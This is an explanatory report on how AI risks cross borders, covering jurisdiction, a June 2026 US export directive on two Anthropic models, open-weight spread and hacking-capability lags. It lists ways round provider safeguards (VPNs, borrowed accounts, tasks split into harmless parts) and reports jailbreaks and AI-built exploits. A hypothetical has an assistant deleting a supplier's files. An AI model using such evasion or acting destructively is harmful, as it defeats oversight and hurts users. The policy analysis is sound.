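# Transboundary AI risks and the limits of national regulation: how models, misuse and computing cross borders

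## How AI is made and delivered across countries, and what a state's law can reach

Transboundary AI risk is the risk that an AI activity carried out in, or controlled from, one state will harm people in another. Companies build and sell AI internationally, while police, courts and regulators work mostly inside national borders. According to estimates in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Most states therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI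 Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a state without a leading developer must govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax".

### How a model is made and used

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or generating computer code. It gains these abilities through training, in which developers feed it very large amounts of data and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units to improve its outputs. These strengths are numbers called weights, which are stored in a file after training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

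The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, therefore requires many advanced chips, data centres to house them, and a company with money and expert staff. The customers can be far away, and some developers rent the computing they train on. Regulators often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

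Running the finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes far less computing than training, but a service with millions of customers still needs many chips, and newer "reasoning" models use more computing per answer. Inference can happen in a different country from training because people can move a model by copying a file.

People get access to models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider needs servers, staff and a way to collect payment, and it can filter requests, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. Users need their own or rented chips, but no further contact with the developer. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a developer cannot recall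 open weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors them.

A developer's model often reaches users through other firms. One company may build a customer service chatbot on a second company's model and run it in a third company's data centre. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that developers can move models between jurisdictions "trivially", but that training or deployment that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

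### Making a rule and enforcing it

Jurisdiction is the legal term for the reach of a state's authority. Jurisdiction to make rules is the power to apply a law to a person or an act, sometimes outside the state's territory. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, for instance by arrest, seizure or inspection. (Lawyers add a third kind, the power of courts to decide disputes, which matters mainly in private lawsuits.) States may enforce only on their own territory. Ryngaert points out in *International jurisdiction law* that a rule aimed at someone abroad can therefore go unenforced unless another state cooperates.

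The basic authority is still the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and France disputed Turkey's right to try a French national for it. The court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, considers this part uncontroversial and a correct statement of present law. The court gave states far more freedom to make rules, leaving them "a wide measure of discretion". Kamminga and Ryngaert both find that states in practice claim less discretion than this and look for a recognised connection to the matter.

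Territory is the most secure basis for a state's jurisdiction. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders, and it may usually claim jurisdiction over an offence that spans several countries if one of the constituent elements occurred at home. States with large markets stretch the principle by setting conditions for market entry. The EU, for example, requires foreign technology companies to follow its data protection rules if they want access to its market.

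A second ground is nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and the companies incorporated under its law, wherever they act. Other states seldom object, but they protested when the United States applied its sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

States also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. A US federal court set out this effects principle in 1945, in a case against the Aluminum Company of America. European authorities have since adopted it in competition law, and Kamminga mentions its use against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The principle's precise content is still disputed. Ryngaert doubts that an effect alone can justify a criminal charge, partly because the accused may have been unable to know whose law applied.

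Two narrower grounds for jurisdiction are the victim's nationality and a threat to the state's security. None of these grounds outranks the others, so several states can have a valid claim to regulate the same act.

### One request through five countries

In a hypothetical case, a user in country A wants to defraud strangers and subscribes to an AI assistant from a reseller in country B. The reseller passes each request to a model hosted on servers in country C. A company in country D trained and controls the model. The assistant writes and sends messages in the language of country E, where a victim believes they come from a bank and transfers her savings. Assume for now that each person and company has property only in their own country and that no treaty applies.

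| Country | Who or what is there | What it could lawfully order | What it could compel by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user | An end to the fraud; surrender of devices and records | Arrest and trial of the user; seizure of devices and money |
| B | The reseller | Identity checks on customers; record-keeping; closure of the user's account | Fines, seizure of records, closure of the business |
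| C | The servers | Safety and record-keeping rules for the data centre | Inspection of the site; seizure or disconnection of machines |
| D | The developer | Tests and safeguards before release; limits on whom the company serves, at home or abroad | Fines, searches, withdrawal of the hosted model |
| E | The victim | A ban on defrauding its residents; conditions for AI services sold there | Blocking of access at home; arrest of the user only if the user travels there |

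Country A has the most direct power over the fraudster, but the complaint is in E and the records that would identify the user are in B, C or D. A's police cannot collect those records in person and have to ask for them.

C has great physical power and undoubted authority over the building and the machines, but it has the weakest legal link to the fraud itself. Ryngaert considers it problematic for a state to claim authority over a foreign transaction merely because an email passed through a local server. C's claim looks somewhat stronger because the fraudulent text was generated on its territory, not just relayed through it, but the claim is hardly settled.

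A sixth country may also be involved if the firm that operates the data centre has its headquarters outside country C. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls such an operator a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis on which its home state can claim authority over activity otherwise outside its jurisdiction. The paper cautions that a claim is not the same as control, which depends on the state's power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

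D is the only one of the five states that can order a change to the model itself, and under the nationality principle its rules can also apply to the company in B and C. It is uncertain whether D can lawfully order the company to hand over logs stored on servers in C, because the order takes effect in an office in D but retrieves evidence from abroad. Western states increasingly issue or plan such orders, and Ryngaert considers their legality an open question. D may also have little reason to act, because nobody in D lost anything.

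E, by contrast, has an excellent legal claim because the fraud was completed on its territory, but everyone responsible is elsewhere. It can ask A to prosecute or extradite the user. The victim can sue the developer in E's courts, but courts in D may refuse to enforce the judgment if they think E had too little connection to the company. If we relax the assumption about property, and the developer has an office, a bank account or many paying customers in E, then E has property to seize or market access to withhold.

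If the user had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on a computer at home, B and C would have no part in the case. The developer in D would have no logs to hand over and no account to close, and D could have imposed safeguards only before the release. Only A could stop the user directly.

### Accident and misuse

The same chain can do harm without any bad intent. Suppose the user in A runs an honest business and asks the assistant to settle an invoice, but the assistant misreads an instruction and deletes a supplier's files in E. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions such as this one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers both in its definition of an AI incident, which includes harm from the development, use or failure of a system.

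Misuse gives a regulator a human wrongdoer to pursue, even if the police cannot catch that person, and fraud is already a crime almost everywhere. After an accident there may be no criminal. Fault may lie with the developer, the reseller or the user, and it is hard to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer detection tools that are trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients elsewhere. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

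### Three separate claims

Arguments about AI and borders often conflate three claims: that harm crosses borders, that law cannot reach the source of that harm, and that regulated firms will move away. Each claim needs different evidence, and the sections below test each one.

The first is the easiest to support. Tran cites the case of an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT, a product of the American company OpenAI, falsely implicated in a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing for defamation, but the claim did not go ahead, which left the questions of jurisdiction and applicable law unanswered. Tran also argues that cross-border harms are inherent in the way companies supply AI and will probably become more frequent and more severe. This is a reasonable inference based on how the industry works rather than on a count of cases.

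The second depends largely on which state is asking. D can easily reach the developer. E may not be able to, and many states in E's position have barely tried. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the twenty except the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. These findings cover existing rules, so they don't show what would happen if more of these governments legislated and tried to enforce their laws. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile even for the EU. He thinks states without such developers should concentrate on how AI is deployed.

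A more basic obstacle is that a state cannot pursue a source it has not identified. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It found particularly evident gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

The third claim concerns regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its business across countries so that the most lenient law applies. Legal principles alone cannot confirm this prediction about what companies will do, but they suggest that moving would give a company less freedom than it might seem. A developer that left D for a more lenient state would escape much of D's authority over its offices and staff, but it would still have to meet the conditions of any market where it wanted to sell. Some states also have rules against evasion, which according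 to Ryngaert can apply to a person who sets up a legal vehicle abroad in order to avoid domestic law. A company may not need to move, however. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the fuller safety paperwork only where the law requires it.

Any of the three can be true without the others. If D is willing to prosecute its own developer for harm in E, the harm has crossed a border but the law can still reach its source. A developer that has always been in D may be beyond E's reach even though it never moved to avoid anyone's rules. A company that does move to a lenient state may keep obeying E's law for years because it wants E's customers.

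## Models offered across borders as online services

Suppose a bookkeeper in Kenya uses a hosted model that an American company runs in a data centre in Virginia. She types a question, known as a prompt, and her app sends it over the internet with a code that identifies her account. The provider's computers check the account and usually screen the prompt for forbidden requests. The model then generates an answer a few characters at a time, and the servers send the text back to Kenya. The model's weights stay in Virginia throughout. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user of such a service never sees the weights, the model's architecture or its source code.

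If the bookkeeper has connected the model to software that acts on its answers, a few lines of text may be a command that her computer carries out. Some providers also keep copies of a model in several countries to shorten delays. The weights have then crossed a border too, though the provider still controls every copy.

### The provider's controls

Every request passes through the provider's machines before it gets to the model, so the provider has several chances to refuse it.

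| Control | What the provider does | Common ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Asks for an email address, a phone number or, for some services, identity documents | A false or borrowed identity; an account bought from someone else |
| Payment details | Compares the bank card's country with the one the customer gave | Another person's card; a reseller who pays the provider |
| Location by internet address | Refuses connections that appear to come from certain countries | A virtual private network (VPN) |
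| Usage monitoring | Looks for dangerous requests and for suspicious patterns across many requests | Many accounts; a task split into harmless-looking parts |
| Shut-off | Closes an account, or withdraws the model from everyone | A new account after a closure; nothing after a full withdrawal, unless someone has copied the weights |

Geoblocking, or blocking by location, relies on the user's IP address. Databases list the country where each address is probably in use. A VPN sends the user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the provider sees that server's address instead. Providers can refuse connections from well-known VPN services, but many companies route their staff through VPNs for security, and a strict block would lock out those staff too.

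When a reseller provides access to a model, the provider sees one business customer with a valid contract, and only the reseller knows who is sending the requests. The provider can require resellers to check their customers, but a reseller earns money from each customer it accepts. Asking for better documents makes false identities more expensive, but it also deters some honest users, who will not upload a passport to use a chatbot.

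The checks work better in combination. If an account from Brazil pays with a Kenyan card and connects from Norway, the provider has reason to look more closely, though the customer may be travelling. Determined users still get through. The American developer Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek have systematically queried its models to copy their abilities.

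None of these signals shows a person's nationality. A Canadian engineer who lives in Texas connects from a Texas address and pays with an American card, while an American on holiday in Portugal looks like a European customer. Only identity documents would show their nationalities, and most services do not ask for any. Because this information was missing, an order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown in June 2026.

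### The directive of June 2026

At the beginning of that month, Anthropic had two new models in use. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as a model for selected organisations and Claude Fable 5 as a general-use version with the same underlying abilities but more safety filters. Those abilities included finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

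On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two of its AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic immediately needed a government licence to export either one or give any foreign person access to it. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States.

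Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Its other models stayed online, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented.

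The two sides gave different reasons for the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak of Fable (a way round its safeguards), and that Anthropic had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. Officials presented their evidence orally, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), so outsiders can hardly judge between these accounts.

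Commerce relaxed the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, it exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, the partners were more than 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that the department ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide the next day.

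*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

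### Whether access counts as an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends an item abroad or releases it to a foreign person. A company plainly exports software when it ships a copy to another country. Under the American rule on "deemed exports", releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. It is much less clear that a provider exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model that stays on its servers.

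Commerce cited two legal grounds in the June letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

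In an advisory opinion, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers. DeButts (2014) summarises both opinions, along with a third.

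The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the case of a hosted model. It covers programs that customers use online and never download. The foreign customer sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, and the Bureau concluded that this involves no export of software. Foreign customers used Fable in much the same way, sending prompts and getting answers back.

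The opinions do leave some room for Commerce's position. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) noted that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of scenarios. In 2009 the Bureau warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows its service will directly help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons. In 2014 it added that an export of technology might occur even without an export of software. That possibility matters more for AI than for an ordinary online program, because a model can give users technical information they did not have before.

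Rozenshtein outlines how one could argue that a model's instructions for building a cyberattack tool count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce restricted the models and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help to develop. It adds that the answers did not exist yet, and that the Bureau has said potential access to technology is not a release.

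Commerce might also say that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can use a large number of its answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model should not make access to it a controlled release.

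Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights most clearly, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have restricted the foreign employees who work with the weights, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

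Sanctions law deals with services more directly, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis for the directive, partly because the underlying statute protects the exchange of "informational materials".

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and asked the judge to vacate the directive. The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion dropped the suit once access returned,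 according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

The legal question is still open. The critics have the better argument under current law, because the Bureau's published position for seventeen years was that a foreigner's remote use of software is not an export. Commerce may change its position, but in the June letter it appeared to assume that it already had the power.

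### The home state's power and the users' position

Legal doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic has its headquarters and many of its staff in the United States, relies heavily on federal contracts, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has strong reasons to comply before contesting an order. The United States also needed no help from another government, because Anthropic could withdraw the models from every user itself. A state that only had users could, acting alone, have done no more than block access on its own territory.

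This power is less precise than it looks. The Commerce Department wanted to keep two models from foreigners, but Americans lost access to them too. Similar models stayed online. If Anthropic was right that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same vulnerabilities, an attacker could have switched to one of them the same evening.

Future orders may be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. If providers build such controls, the US government could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access, and would then face less pressure at home to restore the service.

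Foreign governments had no formal role in deciding to impose or lift the controls. The first exemptions went to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while operators of similar systems abroad had to wait. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt network defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for AI under the EU's own control. Two days after the shutdown, Kohli (2026) drew a similar lesson for India in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. She pointed to businesses around the world that had built their workflows on a model that disappeared overnight.

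Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the "kill switch" description. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), he allows that the directive may have been misguided or disproportionate, but he does not think it was a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The directive's terms support him, since they singled out no country. But the motive made no practical difference to a business in Lyon or Pune that depended on Fable. Its government could not have restored the service, and few governments could offer a replacement.

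### Rules since the letters

No published rule has replaced the private letters. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release, but it expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

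The Center, an advocacy group strongly critical of the administration, considers the framework voluntary "in name only". Kessler's testimony gives this view some support. He said companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. He also said that other government departments had not reviewed the June letter, and that no such review was required. He expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases.

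The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters a great deal to countries that host no frontier developer, because if they cannot examine a model before release, they have to rely on American tests for risks to their own people.

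In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule on remote access, but it concerns computing power. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's subject as access to advanced chips and servers. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), finds that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau also used the rule to delete the export classification for model weights, a Biden-era measure that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Renting chips to train a model is different from querying a finished one, and the legal status of querying is as uncertain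 as it was in June.

Members of Congress have introduced bills on the government's power to restrict models, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. For now, developers have no public standard for what would trigger another letter or how to get it lifted. The Center for Data Innovation fears that developers will become less open about vulnerabilities if disclosing them can lead to a recall. Foreign governments and customers would then also have less information about the services they use.

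## Models that cross borders as files

The US government could take Claude Fable 5 away from users everywhere in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled every copy. An order to the developer does not have this effect once other people have the model's weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers.

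### Publication, theft and distillation

A developer publishes a model by uploading the weights to a public site, usually Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The download is usually free. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The developer can later delete the model's page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Many people who download a model also modify it and share the result. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

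Someone who steals a model's weights gets the file without paying for the training. The thief may be an outsider who breaks into the developer's systems or an employee with access to them. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. Safety filters that run as separate programs on the company's servers do not come with the file, so a stolen model may be less restricted than the service customers use. Police can arrest a thief in their own country and seize a drive, but they would struggle to prove that no other copy exists. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, but another thief might post the weights online, where anyone could download them.

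In distillation, a developer sends an existing model a large number of prompts and trains another model on the answers, without transferring the existing model's weights. Companies often do this with their own models. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops* that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into smaller models that are cheaper to run. A rival that distils someone else's model still has to pay for the answers and its own training, and it needs a reasonably good model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce such answers.

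The copy is incomplete, because the new model is trained on only some of the original's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Fable. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have done well on general tests and poorly on hacking because most of the copied answers concerned general knowledge and programming. This explanation is speculative and depends on Kratsios's allegation being true. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry have also speculated that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, may be an "illegal distillation" of two American ones. Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

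| Route | What the recipient gets | What it costs the recipient | What the maker can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The complete model | Usually nothing for the file; hardware to run it | Nothing already downloaded; it can keep the next version closed |
| Theft | The complete model, perhaps without its filters | A break-in or an insider's help; hardware to run it | Nothing, unless someone finds every copy |
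| Distillation | A new model with some of the original's abilities | Fees for the answers, a starting model and computing for training | Further copying, by closing accounts; not the new model |

The maker's home state has the most power before a model crosses the border. It can forbid a release, require better security or order a company to watch for suspicious customers. Afterwards it can punish people within its reach, but the model stays in use.

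### How far open weights have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only the previous summer. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

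Hugging Face reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. The ATOM totals imply about 56%, but they cover a narrower set of models over a longer period. Hugging Face's count includes models by individuals and loose groups with no clear home country, and these models made up about half of all its downloads over the past four years.

Both figures are based on downloads, not users. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, including requests by software. One company's automated tests may fetch the same small model every night, while another company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The totals also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

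The counts also do not measure how many models crossed a border. A download counts as "Chinese" if the model's developer has its headquarters in China, wherever the downloader is. Hugging Face finds that models typically get the most use in the region where they were developed, so the number of international downloads could be well below the total.

The download figures also do not measure dangerous ability. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights), which are far smaller than the leading open models. To measure actual use, they looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by the most popular open models there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. OpenRouter is just one marketplace, but its figures support the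 conclusion that Chinese developers now lead in open weights.

### How long closed models stay ahead

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It roughly indicates how long a government's restriction on a closed model can work.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested whether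 models could plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index of general ability that combines many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, because the open model needed to beat the closed one in only 5% of random resamplings of the scores. When the open model had to score higher outright, the lag was six months.

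In October, Epoch published a separate comparison for hacking, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, scored 160. That was between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it about six to seven months behind. Some of the scores came from only a few tests.

The most recent estimate is also the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another general index and compared each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model and 93 days behind, or about three months.

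Some of the disagreement is about the date on which to measure the lag. In November, the lag grew by a day for every day without a better open release, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro performed no worse. Epoch's October estimate also counts the time since the open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and the same scores would have given a lag of roughly four to six months if measured on its release date.

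How far an open model lags also depends on the skill measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. In three new simulated attacks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This suggests a lag of about five months in hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of one released four months earlier.

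The choice of tests can matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which would make its estimate too low. Comparisons of public models also miss some of the best closed models, which their developers have not released.

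The lag is not steadily shrinking. AISI found in December that the lag in hacking had broadly held since July, and Epoch's average lag for general ability rose from three months in its 2025 study to four in 2026. Four to seven months is a reasonable planning range for hacking, but the lag for a particular ability could easily fall outside it.

### What open models refuse to do

An open model can be much easier for a criminal to use than a closed model of equal ability. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2, an open model, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of them, as The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

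CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, which implies that the model does refuse some requests. The two organisations presumably asked different questions.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. KrASIA reported that the company delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks, and that it would at first limit the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai can enforce such limits on its own servers, but not on copies of the weights that others have downloaded. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result agrees with what both governments'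 testers found in other open models.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can fix a weakness for all their customers, whereas Z.ai can only publish a better version and hope people switch to it.

### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose that on 1 January a company releases a closed model that is much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its government immediately allows only vetted organisations that defend important systems to use it. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, an open-weight model with the same ability appears around 1 May. If the lag is seven months, it appears around 1 August.

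The calculation assumes that developers somewhere keep publishing weights at the current pace, and that this ability spreads about as fast as hacking ability in general. It also assumes that no other company offers an equally capable closed model, that nobody steals or jailbreaks the restricted model, and that attackers can get the hardware to run the open model.

If officials need six weeks to discover the danger and write the order, the restriction withholds the ability for only two and a half to five and a half months. Restricting the model earlier may extend that period, because foreign developers cannot distil a model that they cannot query. The published lags come mostly from models that anyone could pay to use, so they may understate how long a tightly restricted model would stay ahead.

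Mythos 5 provides a partial check. The American controls on it lasted less than three weeks, but AISI found no open-weight model that matched it at hacking until Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. A fully effective ban starting in June would have withheld that level of ability for about five months.

Defenders can do a lot in five months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers consider GLM-5.3 the first open model with similar ability.

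Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has confirmed it, written and tested a fix, and the users have installed the update. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Software makers therefore need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

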